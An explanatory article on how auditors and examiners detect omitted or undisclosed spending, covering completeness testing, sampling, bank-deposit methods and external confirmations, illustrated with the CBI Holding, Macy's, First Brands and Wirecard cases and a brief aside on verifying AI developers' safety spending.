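# How auditors verify undisclosed spending and procurement by private firms

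## What an auditor checks, and why missing spending is the hard case

An audit is an independent examination of a firm's accounts. The auditor compares entries in the books with evidence such as invoices, contracts, bank statements and warehouse stock, and reports to people who cannot inspect the books themselves, such as shareholders and lenders. This works well for spending the firm recorded, but less well for spending it left out. It also does little for outsiders who want to know about spending the firm recorded properly but did not disclose. Procurement, the process of choosing suppliers and buying from them, adds another difficulty because a purchase can be recorded correctly even if the buyer never invited a competing offer.

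In the early 1990s, managers at CBI Holding, an American drug wholesaler, hid purchases by holding back some of the invoices for goods that manufacturers had delivered. Those debts never reached the ledger, the firm's master record of transactions and balances. CBI still had to pay at least some of the invoices to keep deliveries coming. Its managers recorded these payments as "advances", which weren't tied to particular invoices, so that nobody would ask about the missing ones.

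Leaving out purchases raises profit by the amount omitted if the stock is counted honestly. A wholesaler works out the cost of what it sold by adding the year's purchases to opening stock and subtracting closing stock. With opening stock of $10 million, purchases of $50 million and closing stock of $12 million, the cost is $48 million. If managers leave out $3 million of purchases and closing stock is still $12 million, the cost drops to $45 million and profit rises by $3 million.

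CBI's auditor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, declared the company's accounts fair in both 1992 and 1993. According to the U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, in *In re CBI Holding Company, Inc., et al*, Ernst & Young found $292,000 of unrecorded debts in 1992 and missed a further $1.82 million. In 1993 it found $1.4 million and missed $7.5 million. It therefore found about a seventh of the omitted amount in the first year and a sixth in the second. The fraud came out in February 1994, when the former controller (head of accounting) of a CBI subsidiary told an Ernst & Young auditor about it. The court upheld a finding of malpractice against the firm, reversed a finding of fraud, and sent the question of damages back to the lower court.

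### Occurrence, completeness and the direction of a test

Managers who present accounts make several claims, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sorts these assertions into five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. The two that matter most for hidden spending are occurrence, the claim that everything recorded happened, and completeness, the claim that the firm recorded everything it should have.

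Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for the order, delivery note and supplier's invoice behind it. An invented purchase will lack these documents unless someone has forged them. To test completeness, the auditor starts with a document or event that exists whether or not the firm recorded it, then looks for the entry. Laudato, a technical adviser at the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), uses the example of debts a firm owes its suppliers. Testing the recorded debts helps the auditor find out whether they exist, but not whether others are missing. To find missing debts, the auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

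A sample drawn from a firm's record of purchases cannot include a purchase the firm left out, even if the auditor checks every entry. If a firm made 1,000 payments in a year, and 30 of them were for purchases it never recorded, a sample of 60 recorded purchases would include none of those purchases, but a random sample of 60 payments would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 30.

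Auditors cannot detect missing spending by projecting from a sample of a list that omits it. In *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, the PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who tests every twentieth item out of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items, and projects $60,000 for the whole. That projection applies only to the list from which the auditor drew the sample. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors who suspect omissions to sample from a source that includes them, such as cash payments made after the year-end.

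Some auditors still test in the wrong direction. In December 2023, ACCA listed common failings from its recent reviews of audit files. Some auditors had tested debts to suppliers against invoices instead of looking for debts that the client had not recorded. Others had tested sales by checking that the invoice numbers ran in sequence, which ACCA said effectively confirmed only that the accounting system could number invoices in order.

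At CBI, though, the auditors did start with the right records. They went through payments made after the year-end, including those for the missing purchases, but did not trace them to a delivery date. Burton Lifland, the bankruptcy judge who first tried the case, examined the working papers in detail and found in *Bankruptcy Services, Inc. v. Ernst & Young (In Re CBI Holding Co.)* (2000) that the auditors had asked managers what "advance" meant and written down the answer, but never tested it with a supplier. Even a true answer would not have shown whether the goods arrived before or after the year-end, which the test was meant to establish. A completeness test therefore needs a source that includes the omitted items, and auditors have to trace each item in it to evidence of when the goods arrived.

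The firm's motive determines which test matters more. Managers who want the firm to look profitable have reason to leave spending out. If they have promised to spend on something, they have reason to record more than they spent, and the occurrence test matters more.

### Three meanings of "undisclosed"

People use "undisclosed" for three different situations, and a control that deals with one can be useless for the others.

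Sometimes the firm never recorded the spending, as at CBI. Auditors then test whether the ledger is complete by comparing it with evidence from outside the ledger, such as payment records, delivery notes, suppliers' and banks' files, or a physical count of what the money bought. Making the ledger public does not help much, because even if a law had forced CBI to publish its whole ledger, the figures would still have been wrong.

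Sometimes a firm has recorded the spending in its books but not published it. Depending on the filing duties in its home country, a privately held firm can keep an accurate ledger and show the public very little of it. A completeness test will find nothing missing from the ledger. Auditors also test whether the accounts include every disclosure the reporting rules require, but where the rules don't require a figure, an auditor can properly approve accounts that leave it out. An outsider who wants the figure needs a right to see the books, a rule that compels publication or, failing both, an insider willing to talk.

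Sometimes the public sees spending only as part of a larger total. A retailer, for example, may publish its operating costs but not its parcel bill. Even if the total is accurate, to verify the smaller figure someone has to define the category, obtain the breakdown, and test whether the entries belong in it, which auditors call testing classification. Shared costs, such as a building or an employee who works on two projects, make this difficult because the rule for dividing them can change the result substantially. A firm that wants a category to look large can shift real costs into it without inventing any transactions. Every invoice would then pass an occurrence test and the total would pass a completeness test, but the category would still be wrong.

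This question arises with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they spend very large sums on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run those models. Outsiders can see much of this spending only inside larger totals. Developers also make claims about safety spending, which is the money, staff time and compute they say they devote to making their models safe. There is no agreed definition of safety spending, and critics dispute whether one developer, OpenAI, kept a pledge of computing power for safety research.

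### How large an error matters, and how sure the auditor is

Auditors plan their work around materiality, the size above which an error or omission could change a reader's decision, so they do not try to find every missing dollar. For each account they set a limit, which the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement. This is the largest error the account can contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. In the PCAOB's example, an account of $1 million has a limit of $50,000. If a sample suggests an error of $10,000, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true error is below the limit, but if it suggests an error close to $50,000, the true error may well be above it.

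In a recent case at the American department store chain Macy's, an employee in charge of accounting for small-package deliveries hid between $132 million and $154 million of delivery expenses over about three years, Fortune (2024) reported. The company recognised about $4.36 billion of such expenses in that period. A later Fortune (2024) report gave the final hidden amount as $151 million, or roughly 3.5% of the total. Macy's investigated and concluded that the effect on earlier years and quarters was not material, NBC Boston reported.

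That conclusion may be sound for an investor judging the whole company. It would not much help someone who wanted to know what Macy's spends on small packages, because $151 million is a larger share of that bill. An ordinary audit uses a threshold suited to the company's size, so a single line of spending can be badly wrong without the error reaching the threshold. Anyone who cares about that line has to ask for work with a threshold set specifically for it.

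ACCA found that some auditors had treated an item as low risk because the recorded amount was small, without asking what the client might have left out. A large omission would also make the recorded amount small.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion offers. A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which Laudato calls "a high but not absolute level", and the auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came up to suggest a material error. ACCA explains that every engagement under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than the annual accounts, must provide one of these two levels. The standard could apply to a report on one category of a firm's spending.

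An agreed-upon procedures engagement offers no assurance. The client and the accountant agree on a list of tests, the accountant performs them and reports the findings, and readers draw their own conclusions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international auditing standards, stated in its *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) that the accountant gathers no evidence for an opinion "in any form". The final version, *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)*, covers engagements agreed from January 2022 onwards. The IAASB says regulators, funding bodies and creditors are among those who request these reports.

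The format suits narrow questions, and its usefulness depends on which tests are on the list. Suppose the only test is to match 50 recorded payments to 50 invoices. The report can truthfully state that all 50 matched, and a hurried reader may conclude that nothing is wrong, even though this test could not have found a payment missing from the records.

A forensic audit starts from a suspicion. The investigator follows particular people and transactions, looks for concealment, and collects evidence that may have to stand up in court. Macy's needed this kind of investigation to identify the employee responsible. After CBI's controller told its lead auditor about $6 million to $7 million of disguised debts, Ernst & Young began a wider investigation in March 1994 and quickly found $5 million of them. The auditors had been looking at many of the relevant payments for months, but now they knew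 which ones to distrust.

### Who audits, and how an outsider gets to the books

Many countries require companies that are above a certain size or have publicly traded shares to appoint an outside auditor. This statutory auditor gives an opinion on the annual accounts, mainly for the benefit of the owners. A state auditor, often called the auditor general, is an independent public office that audits government bodies. State auditors commonly check things that a statutory auditor does not, such as whether a ministry followed the purchasing rules or got value for money. Their powers cover public bodies and public money, but generally do not extend to everything in a private supplier's ledger.

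An outsider can reach a private firm's records by law, by contract or by consent. The legal routes include the statutory auditor's right to see the books, the powers of tax inspectors, and litigation. A lawsuit opened Ernst & Young's files on CBI, so Lifland could cite trial exhibits that included the audit plans, where Ernst & Young had marked CBI's debts to suppliers as "high risk".

A contract gives an outsider whatever rights the parties wrote into it. In May 1991 the investment firm Trust Company of the West put $20 million into CBI and received 48% of the company, two of the five board seats and one of the three audit committee seats. Most outsiders will never get terms this good. Even with them, the firm did not find the missing invoices, and it took control of CBI only after the informants had spoken.

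Auditors depend on consent more often than it seems, even in a statutory audit. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from the Kenyan accountants' institute, explains that when an auditor writes to a supplier to ask what the client owes, the request ordinarily includes the client's permission for the supplier to answer. The client's managers therefore have some control over the evidence, even though the supplier is independent. When an outsider has only the firm's consent to rely on, the firm decides which records to show and for how long, and it can refuse the next request without giving a reason.

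## Looking for missing entries in the firm's own records

An auditor with access to a firm's files can find many omissions without asking anyone outside the firm. A purchase usually produces an order, a signed delivery receipt, a supplier's invoice and, some weeks later, a bank record of the payment. A manager who wants to keep the purchase out of the ledger has to conceal all of these, but many conceal only one or two.

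### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Auditors call the main set of tests the search for unrecorded liabilities, which are debts missing from the firm's accounts. The textbook chapter *Auditing the Purchasing Process* gives the usual steps. The auditor first asks managers how they make sure that the year-end accounts include every debt. Their answer proves little, but it helps the auditor work out which files should exist.

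The auditor then takes the larger purchases and payments from the weeks after the year-end and checks when the goods arrived. Suppose the year ends on 31 December and the firm pays a supplier $80,000 on 20 January, against an invoice dated 4 January. If the warehouse signed for the goods on 28 December, the firm already owed the money at the year-end, and the $80,000 should appear among its debts at that date. This cut-off test checks whether the firm recorded a transaction in the right period. Services have no delivery note, so the auditor uses the dates when the supplier did the work.

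Later payments show only the debts that the firm has paid by the time the auditor looks. A manager can ask a friendly supplier to wait for payment until the auditors have gone. The auditor therefore also goes through orders, invoices and goods-received notes (the warehouse's signed records of deliveries) that nobody has matched to each other. A December goods-received note with no invoice is a strong lead, because the firm has the goods and probably owes for them. An order with no invoice or goods-received note is a weaker lead, since the supplier may not have delivered.

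Many suppliers also send each customer a monthly statement of the amount owed. The auditor compares it with the firm's balance for that supplier and explains every difference, such as a payment still in the post. The textbook chapter says the auditor might also contact suppliers with small or zero balances. A balance may be small only because invoices are missing. An employee could have altered or withheld a statement from the firm's files, so it is weaker evidence than an external confirmation, which the supplier sends straight to the auditor.

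*Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a training scenario from the US Defense Department's inspector general, combines several of these steps in the audit of a defence agency. While tracing a sample of transactions to the agency's detailed list of debts, the auditors noticed that some invoices were not on it. Managers could not explain why, but lower-level employees explained that their superiors had told them to leave transactions out so that the agency would seem to manage its money better. The auditors then compared invoices, delivery documents and payments to establish when each debt arose, and found that 85 of 120 transactions had no entry. Managers admitted the scheme when the auditors showed them the results.

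That is 71% of the 120 transactions tested, but the scenario does not describe how the auditors chose them, so the same rate cannot be assumed for all the agency's debts. The documents showed that entries were missing, which could have been a bookkeeping failure. The auditors learned it was fraud when employees explained the reason in interviews.

### Bank statements, number gaps and matching documents

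The auditor can also test payments for the whole year. The auditor gets the statements for every bank account, matches each withdrawal to a ledger entry by date, amount and payee, and asks about any that remain unmatched. Checking the payee matters because a payment can be recorded in the right amount under the wrong name. Some unmatched withdrawals are harmless, such as bank charges that the bookkeeper has not yet entered. Transfers to an unfamiliar account need closer attention because the firm may hold an account that managers did not mention.

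Auditors can do an easier check when documents are numbered. If a warehouse numbers its goods-received notes in sequence and the ledger skips from note 4,316 to note 4,319, the auditor asks for 4,317 and 4,318. These may be cancelled forms or records of purchases missing from the ledger. The check fails when staff accept goods without filling in a note or keep a second pad of forms for purchases they want to hide.

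Most larger firms also run a three-way match, which compares the order, the goods-received note and the invoice before payment. It mainly protects the firm against paying for goods it never ordered or received, so it is better evidence that recorded purchases occurred than that all purchases were recorded. To look for missing entries, the auditor needs the list of items that failed to match and the payments that bypassed the match. Staff often pay for rent, legal advice and urgent purchases without a formal order, and a manager can use the same route for improper spending.

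None of these checks deals well with a supplier that the firm's own managers control, which accountants call a related party. The order, delivery and invoice may all be genuine and the ledger entry accurate, while the firm pays double the market price or buys something it does not need. The auditor therefore has to find out who owns the supplier. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, suggests some ways to do this in *Examples of Possible Audit Procedures to Address the Assessed Risks*, an appendix to its fraud standard. Auditors can match the supplier list against the staff list by computer to find shared addresses or telephone numbers. They can also investigate whether a related party is behind a large, unusual deal near the year-end, and where the money came from. The computer match will miss a manager who uses a cousin's company with its own address, so auditors also need company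 registers and interviews.

### How many payments to test

A large firm makes too many payments for an auditor to trace each one by hand, so the auditor usually takes a sample. Let p be the share of bank payments that have no ledger entry. The chance that one randomly chosen payment does have an entry is 1 − p, and the chance that all n payments in a sample have one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing entry is therefore

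1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of payments have no entry, the auditor needs 299 payments for a 95% chance of finding one. The required number rises quickly as omissions get rarer:

| Share of payments with no entry | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A rough rule is to divide 3 by the share. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close enough when the sample is small compared with the total.

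The formula counts payments and ignores their size. If a firm makes 20,000 payments and hides one large one, a random sample of 299 has about a 1.5% chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by making each payment's chance of selection proportional to its value. If the omitted payments are 1% of all payments by number but 10% by value, the auditor can put 10% into the formula, and 29 selections are enough.

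The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every omission they see. Ernst & Young's staff saw the relevant CBI payments but accepted the word "advance". If an auditor spots only half of the omissions in the sample, checking 299 payments gives a 78% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance requires checking 598.

A clean sample of 299 payments supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of payments lack a ledger entry. In a firm with 20,000 payments, almost 200 could still lack one. The sample covers only the bank accounts on the auditor's list, so it excludes accounts that managers kept secret, bills the firm has not yet paid, and purchases that another company made on its behalf. The test also does not detect false entries, such as a payment for the chief executive's holiday home recorded as "consulting".

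### Working out what the books should show

Tax examiners have a similar problem with revenue, because a shopkeeper who hides sales will not keep a list of them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) trains its staff to estimate the true figure from other evidence, and describes the methods in *4.10.4 Examination of Income* (2025), a part of its staff manual. The bank deposits method starts from the idea that people who receive money either deposit it or spend it. (They can also keep it as cash, which the examiner adds separately.)

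An imaginary shop buys and sells without credit and reports sales of $440,000. The examiner adds up the deposits in all the owner's accounts, subtracts money that did not come from sales, and adds sales money that the owner spent without depositing it.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deposits in all business and personal accounts | $520,000 |
| Less a $50,000 loan and $20,000 moved between accounts | −$70,000 |
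| Plus business costs paid in cash | +$40,000 |
| Plus household costs paid in cash | +$30,000 |
| Less a cash gift from a relative | −$10,000 |
| **Estimated sales** | **$510,000** |
| Sales on the tax return | $440,000 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **$70,000** |

The examiner works out the $40,000 of cash costs indirectly. The accounts held $20,000 at the start of the year and $40,000 at the end, so $500,000 must have left them (20,000 + 520,000 − 40,000). Household bills, equipment and transfers took $140,000, which leaves $360,000 for business costs. The owner claimed $400,000 on the tax return, so he or she either paid the other $40,000 from the till or made it up. The IRS accepts that the method cannot distinguish hidden sales from invented costs. The tax bill is the same either way, but someone checking whether a firm spent what it claimed would need to know which it was.

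The source and application of funds method compares everything the owner spent or saved with every known source of money. The shop's owner paid $400,000 in business costs and $150,000 for the household and equipment, and the bank balance rose by $20,000, for a total of $570,000. Reported sales, the loan and the gift total only $500,000, which again leaves $70,000 unexplained.

Under the mark-up method, the examiner estimates sales from what the shop bought. If its goods cost $300,000 and it normally sells at 70% above cost, sales should have been $510,000. The three methods agree here because the example is invented. In practice, an owner may answer that some deposits were gifts, that the cash came from earlier years' savings, or that thieves took some of the stock. The IRS tells examiners to ask early how much cash the owner has at home, before the owner knows how large a gap needs explaining.

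US law lets the IRS use these methods to look for unreported income only if it already has a reasonable indication that such income is likely, for example because known spending exceeds reported income. The Supreme Court accepted in 1954 that the estimate need not be exact if it is reasonable in the circumstances. Another federal court called the bank deposits method "not an exact science", and the Department of Justice quotes that passage in its tax manual.

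An auditor looking for hidden spending can reverse this arithmetic. The opening balance plus money in, minus the closing balance, gives the total that left the bank. If, after allowing for cheques still in the post, $500,000 left the shop's accounts but its ledger shows payments of only $470,000, then $30,000 has no entry. This method covers every payment without sampling, but only for accounts the auditor knows about. The IRS warns that yearly totals can agree when monthly ones do not, because an owner can adjust deposits late in the year to make the total fit, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each month.

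Auditors can also use the mark-up method in reverse, to check whether recorded purchases are too low. When the imaginary wholesaler's managers cut its recorded cost of goods from $48 million to $45 million by leaving out purchases, its gross profit rises from 20% to 25% of its $60 million in sales. An auditor who knows that the firm has made about 20% for years has a reason to look for missing invoices, although better prices from suppliers could also explain the change. The auditor then has to find any missing invoices through the search for unrecorded liabilities.

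### First Brands

First Brands, a private American car-parts company, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. It had raised a great deal of money outside ordinary loans, partly through factoring, in which a firm sells its customers' unpaid invoices to a finance company (a factor) for immediate cash. If the sale is genuine, the factor owns the invoices and the seller has no loan to record. First Brands also borrowed through special-purpose entities, separate legal companies that held inventory as security for lenders.

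Court filings listed $6.1 billion of debt on First Brands' balance sheet, $2.3 billion of off-balance-sheet financing, $2.3 billion of factoring liabilities and $800 million owed under supply-chain finance, according to Global Trade Review's *First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory*. The balance sheet therefore showed little more than half of these sums as debt. The four figures add up to $11.5 billion, but the total is uncertain because the categories were not additive and no single account of the company's obligations reconciled them, according to National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion*. The Department of Justice said the company had over $9 billion in liabilities and $12 million in the bank, as CBS News reported in *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted on fraud charges*.

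The auditor, BDO USA, had approved the accounts without qualification shortly before the problems became public, according to *Konkursade bolaget valde BDO för att det var "mindre strikt"*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid that summarises Financial Times reporting. BDO has said it knew of no hidden debts.

In April 2026 Martin De Luca, a lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed as examiner, filed an interim report describing "widespread fraud" against the factors. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* reports his finding that First Brands had raised money by sending factors spreadsheets with falsified invoice data. The factors typically did not see the invoices or check the data against the company's own database. Customers paid First Brands, which was supposed to pass the money to the factors. In at least one programme,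 it could repay the factor with cash from newly sold invoices.

An auditor tracing First Brands' bank payments would have found money going to the factors. First Brands could have explained these payments innocently, as money it had collected from customers on the factors' behalf. To test that explanation, the auditor would have had to match each payment to a factor with a receipt from the customer named on the invoice, much as Ernst & Young needed to match CBI's advances with deliveries. Investigators did similar work after the bankruptcy. By 21 November 2025 they had reconciled $105.9 million of receipts, of which only $4.4 million matched invoices that factors had bought, according to Chapter11Cases' *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*. This does not prove that the other factored invoices were false, because customers may have paid some of them earlier or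 not yet paid, but it is what one would expect if many were.

De Luca also identified 36 transfers between 2021 and 2025, totaling $720 million, to the founder, Patrick James, or to entities he controlled, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy*. James denies fraud. His lawyers replied that the transfers appeared in the company's ledger and that the examiner had ignored about $600 million that came back, Global Trade Review reported. If they are right about the ledger, tracing payments from bank statements to ledger entries would have found nothing missing. An auditor would have needed to ask who received the money and what First Brands got in return.

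The same difficulty arises with a property deal that De Luca questioned. When First Brands bought a company called UCI in 2020, UCI's real estate in Illinois went to a firm that James owned, which leased it back to First Brands businesses. The rent on such a lease can pass a document check because the building and the lease both exist. In a cruder case, eleven days before the bankruptcy, a European subsidiary made an "advance payment" of about $1.2 million to Novares, a car-parts group that another of James's companies had bought. It paid Novares again two days later. Employees told De Luca that the payments had no valid justification and that someone had created an invoice afterwards, although a finance chief on James's side said the companies had intended to sign a service contract. An auditor who checked only that an invoice existed would have passed the payments, so the computer record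 of when someone created it would have been more useful.

How much of this BDO could have found is disputed. According to Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags*, a former executive told De Luca that the company chose BDO because it seemed "less rigorous". Other witnesses said BDO did not directly access the company's main record systems, such as its Oracle software, or consistently verify information independently. If so, this would have weakened every test described above, because managers could have removed inconvenient items from the files before handing them over. BDO rejects these claims as hearsay from people involved in the fraud, and points out that De Luca neither interviewed its staff nor reviewed its files. De Luca said he needed to do more work before judging whether the audits met professional standards.

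The evidence does seem to have been available to someone who controlled the company. Charles Moore, who took over as chief executive, testified that within weeks of arriving he had found fake invoices and assets pledged to more than one lender, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands New CEO Says Managers Admit Firm Faked Invoices* (2025). But he had advantages an auditor lacks, including managers who were ready to confess.

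De Luca's inquiry stopped when he had spent his $7 million budget, and the court refused him more money. The National Law Review reported that the judge moved the remaining cases into liquidation on 1 September 2026. James and his brother Edward have pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, while two other former executives have pleaded guilty.

### What auditors must do about fraud

BDO argues in its defence that auditing standards recognise that an auditor may be unable to detect this kind of fraud, in which several people collude. The IAASB (2025) has revised the international standard on fraud, ISA 240, for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. If a firm's financial year starts in January, the revised standard will first apply to the audit of its 2027 accounts, unless its auditor adopts it early.

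The revision keeps the basic division of duties. According to an IAASB fact sheet, managers and directors have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, and the auditor must plan and carry out the work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement due to fraud. But auditors must apply what the IAASB calls a "fraud lens" when they assess risks, and follow clearer requirements once they find or suspect fraud. They must also be more open about fraud in their reports on publicly traded entities, but this will do little for outsiders who want to know about a private firm.

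National versions differ. Britain's Financial Reporting Council has issued its own revision with the same starting date, according to its page for *ISA (UK) 240*. Auditors of private American companies such as First Brands follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Cohn noted in *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard* that the institute's standards board proposed an update to its fraud standard days before the international revision came out.

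## Checking the firm against its banks, suppliers and tax files

Outsiders keep their own records of many of a firm's transactions. A supplier records each invoice it sends, a bank records each payment, and in many countries employers and banks tell the tax authority what they pay people. Managers can remove a document from the firm's files, but they usually can't change an outsider's records. At CBI, the suppliers' ledgers would probably have shown which overdue invoices each "advance" settled.

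### How external confirmation works

Auditors can check a firm's records against those of its bank or supplier through external confirmation, which means asking the bank or supplier to write to them directly. Under ISA 505, the international standard on these requests, the auditor must control the exchange. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that the auditor decides what to ask and who should answer. Writing to a named person who knows the account produces better evidence and makes a reply more likely.

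The American rules for listed companies are similar. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor selects the items, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly, because anyone who handles a letter on the way could alter it. If a supplier mistakenly sends its reply to the client, the auditor asks the supplier to send it again and, if nothing comes, treats the request as unanswered. Replies that come from a different address than the one the auditor wrote to, or that don't identify the sender, are warning signs. An answer given only by telephone doesn't count as a confirmation.

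Many auditors now send requests through an online intermediary. They have to check whether it is secure and whether the client could override its controls, for instance because the client owns part of it.

The wording of the request affects how reliable the reply is. A positive request asks the supplier to reply whether or not it agrees. If the request states the balance, a busy clerk may sign without checking it. Leaving the amount blank forces someone to look it up, but fewer suppliers tend to reply. A negative request asks for a reply only if the supplier disagrees, so silence may mean that the balance is right or that the letter was thrown away. The PCAOB doesn't accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own, and British auditors are not allowed to use them at all, according to the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023).

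Managers can also refuse to let the auditor write to someone, such as a supplier, often citing a legal dispute with them. Under ISA 505, the auditor must ask for the reason, look for evidence that it is true, consider whether the refusal points to fraud, and try to get the evidence another way. If the refusal is unreasonable or the other evidence falls short, the auditor must tell the board and decide how this affects the audit opinion.

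### When no answer comes

If a bank or supplier doesn't answer a confirmation request, the auditor first sends a reminder. If that fails, the auditor uses what the standards call alternative procedures. For a debt to a supplier, these are largely the steps used to search for unrecorded liabilities. For a bank balance, the auditor can view the account on the bank's own secure website. The FRC also suggests going to the bank with the client's managers to get the confirmation in person.

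Under ISA 505, an auditor may need a bank or supplier to reply to a confirmation request because the other available evidence is too weak or comes only from managers whom the auditor has reason to doubt. If the reply never arrives, the auditor has to consider qualifying the audit opinion.

American auditors may skip the extra work on an unanswered request if the accounts would still pass with the whole amount counted as an error. Suppose an auditor asks 40 customers to confirm that they owe the firm $2 million in total, and two customers who supposedly owe $50,000 between them don't reply. The auditor can assume that the $50,000 is false, project that error to the customers outside the sample, and check whether the resulting error is large enough to matter.

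The shortcut of counting the entire recorded balance as an error fails for hidden debts. If the ledger shows that the firm owes a supplier nothing, the shortcut adds zero to the estimate, even if the true debt is several million dollars. An older American standard, PCAOB's *The Confirmation Process*, allowed it only in tests for overstated amounts. An auditor looking for omissions should therefore follow up with suppliers that have small or zero balances as persistently as with those that have large ones.

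### Asking about what the ledger omits

Auditors often choose whom to write to by working down the list of recorded balances. Suppose a firm records a debt of $400,000 to one supplier and nothing to another, which it owes $900,000. The auditor writes only to the first supplier, which truthfully confirms the $400,000, so the check doesn't reveal that the accounts understate the firm's debts by $900,000.

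*The Confirmation Process* suggests testing for completeness by choosing from a list of the firm's suppliers instead of the ledger of amounts owed. The auditor can also rank suppliers by how much the firm paid them over the past two years. A supplier that used to receive $5 million a year and now has a recorded balance of zero would be near the top of that list, but near the bottom of one sorted by balance. A blank request, which asks the supplier to fill in the balance, suits this test well because a supplier may sign a form that already shows "$0" without checking it. Neither list will include a supplier that the firm has never recorded or paid from a known account.

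Suppliers usually have a reason to report every unpaid invoice, since they want the money. But that reason is weaker if the supplier depends on the firm for most of its sales, and it may disappear if the firm's managers own the supplier. The founder of First Brands, for example, owned the landlord of its Illinois buildings. A letter from that landlord could have confirmed the rent without helping anyone judge whether it was fair. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider such motives when choosing whom to ask.

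Banks are generally more independent, but the standard American request covers too little. The client or auditor lists the accounts and balances, and the bank checks the list. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which helped to design the form, warns on its page for the *Standard Form to Confirm Account Balance Information with Financial Institutions* (2020) that it is "not designed to discover information" missing from the request. Texas's regulator of consumer lenders, the Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner, uses a version (*Standard Form to Confirm Account Balance Information with Financial Institutions*, 2025) that requests details of any other accounts that come to the bank's attention, but adds that the bank is not expected to make a detailed search. An honest bank could therefore complete the form without revealing a secret account that the client holds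 there.

Commonwealth Bank publishes an Australian form for requesting details of all account balances in the customer's favour. Its separate form for treasury business also asks staff to add relevant information that the customer or auditor left out. Auditors can use these forms to test completeness within one bank, but not to find accounts elsewhere, so they still have to follow transfers to unfamiliar accounts and ask about banks the firm used in the past.

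Electronic access can bring back the older problem of missed accounts. An auditor who connects to a bank through software may see accurate balances for three accounts and have no way of knowing that a fourth exists. The FRC warns that such connections may not provide evidence of completeness.

When auditors write to a bank to confirm a firm's cash, they can also ask about its debts. The PCAOB says they should consider asking about credit lines, other loans and guarantees, depending on the risk. A loan that managers didn't disclose is a useful lead on hidden spending, because the firm may have spent the money without passing it through its main accounts.

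### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, processed card payments for merchants. It said that partner companies processed payments in countries where it had no licence, mostly in Asia, and shared the income with it. A trustee supposedly held much of this income for Wirecard in trust accounts. Wirecard's auditor was EY (formerly Ernst & Young).

Wirecard recorded money that didn't exist. Confirmation should catch this kind of false entry most easily, because the auditor has the name of a bank and an amount, and needs only to ask the bank.

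According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard used accounts supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore to settle balances with its partners. In 2019, Wirecard said the balances had moved to the Philippines, and EY said it had seen statements for the accounts there. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account with the bank.

After whistleblowers' allegations appeared in the Financial Times, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists the evidence the company supplied, including contracts, invoices, and balance confirmations from the partners and the trustees. A trustee's letter about money in a bank is weaker evidence than the bank's own reply, because the auditor has to trust the person who claims to be holding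 the money. *The Confirmation Process* had already told American auditors to be especially sceptical when the party replying is the custodian of a large part of the client's assets.

KPMG received neither bank confirmations nor account statements for the trustee accounts because the first trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard and no longer answered the company's enquiries, according to KPMG's report as quoted by the investors' law firm Schirp & Partner. KPMG therefore could not sufficiently verify payments of around €1 billion. It also could not conclusively assess the reliability of confirmations that Wirecard had sent to EY, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG's Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. If Wirecard passed those documents on itself, EY did not control the exchange as ISA 505 requires.

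Wirecard presented this result as good news, announcing in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (28 April 2020) that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts. But KPMG had been unable to trace the transactions. NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits* reported that the outside companies holding the information had not cooperated and that original bank records were missing. KPMG therefore could not check those records for evidence of falsification.

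The banks' own answers were much clearer. The Bank of the Philippine Islands called a document naming Wirecard as a client "spurious", the Macau Daily Times reported. BDO Unibank, a Philippine bank unconnected with First Brands' auditor, said its officers' signatures had been forged on a document about a Wirecard account. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, according to BTW Media. Four days later the company's board conceded that the money probably did not exist (*Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company*, 2020). The sum, about $2.1 billion, was a quarter of the balance sheet, ANSA (2020) reported. Wirecard became insolvent the same month.

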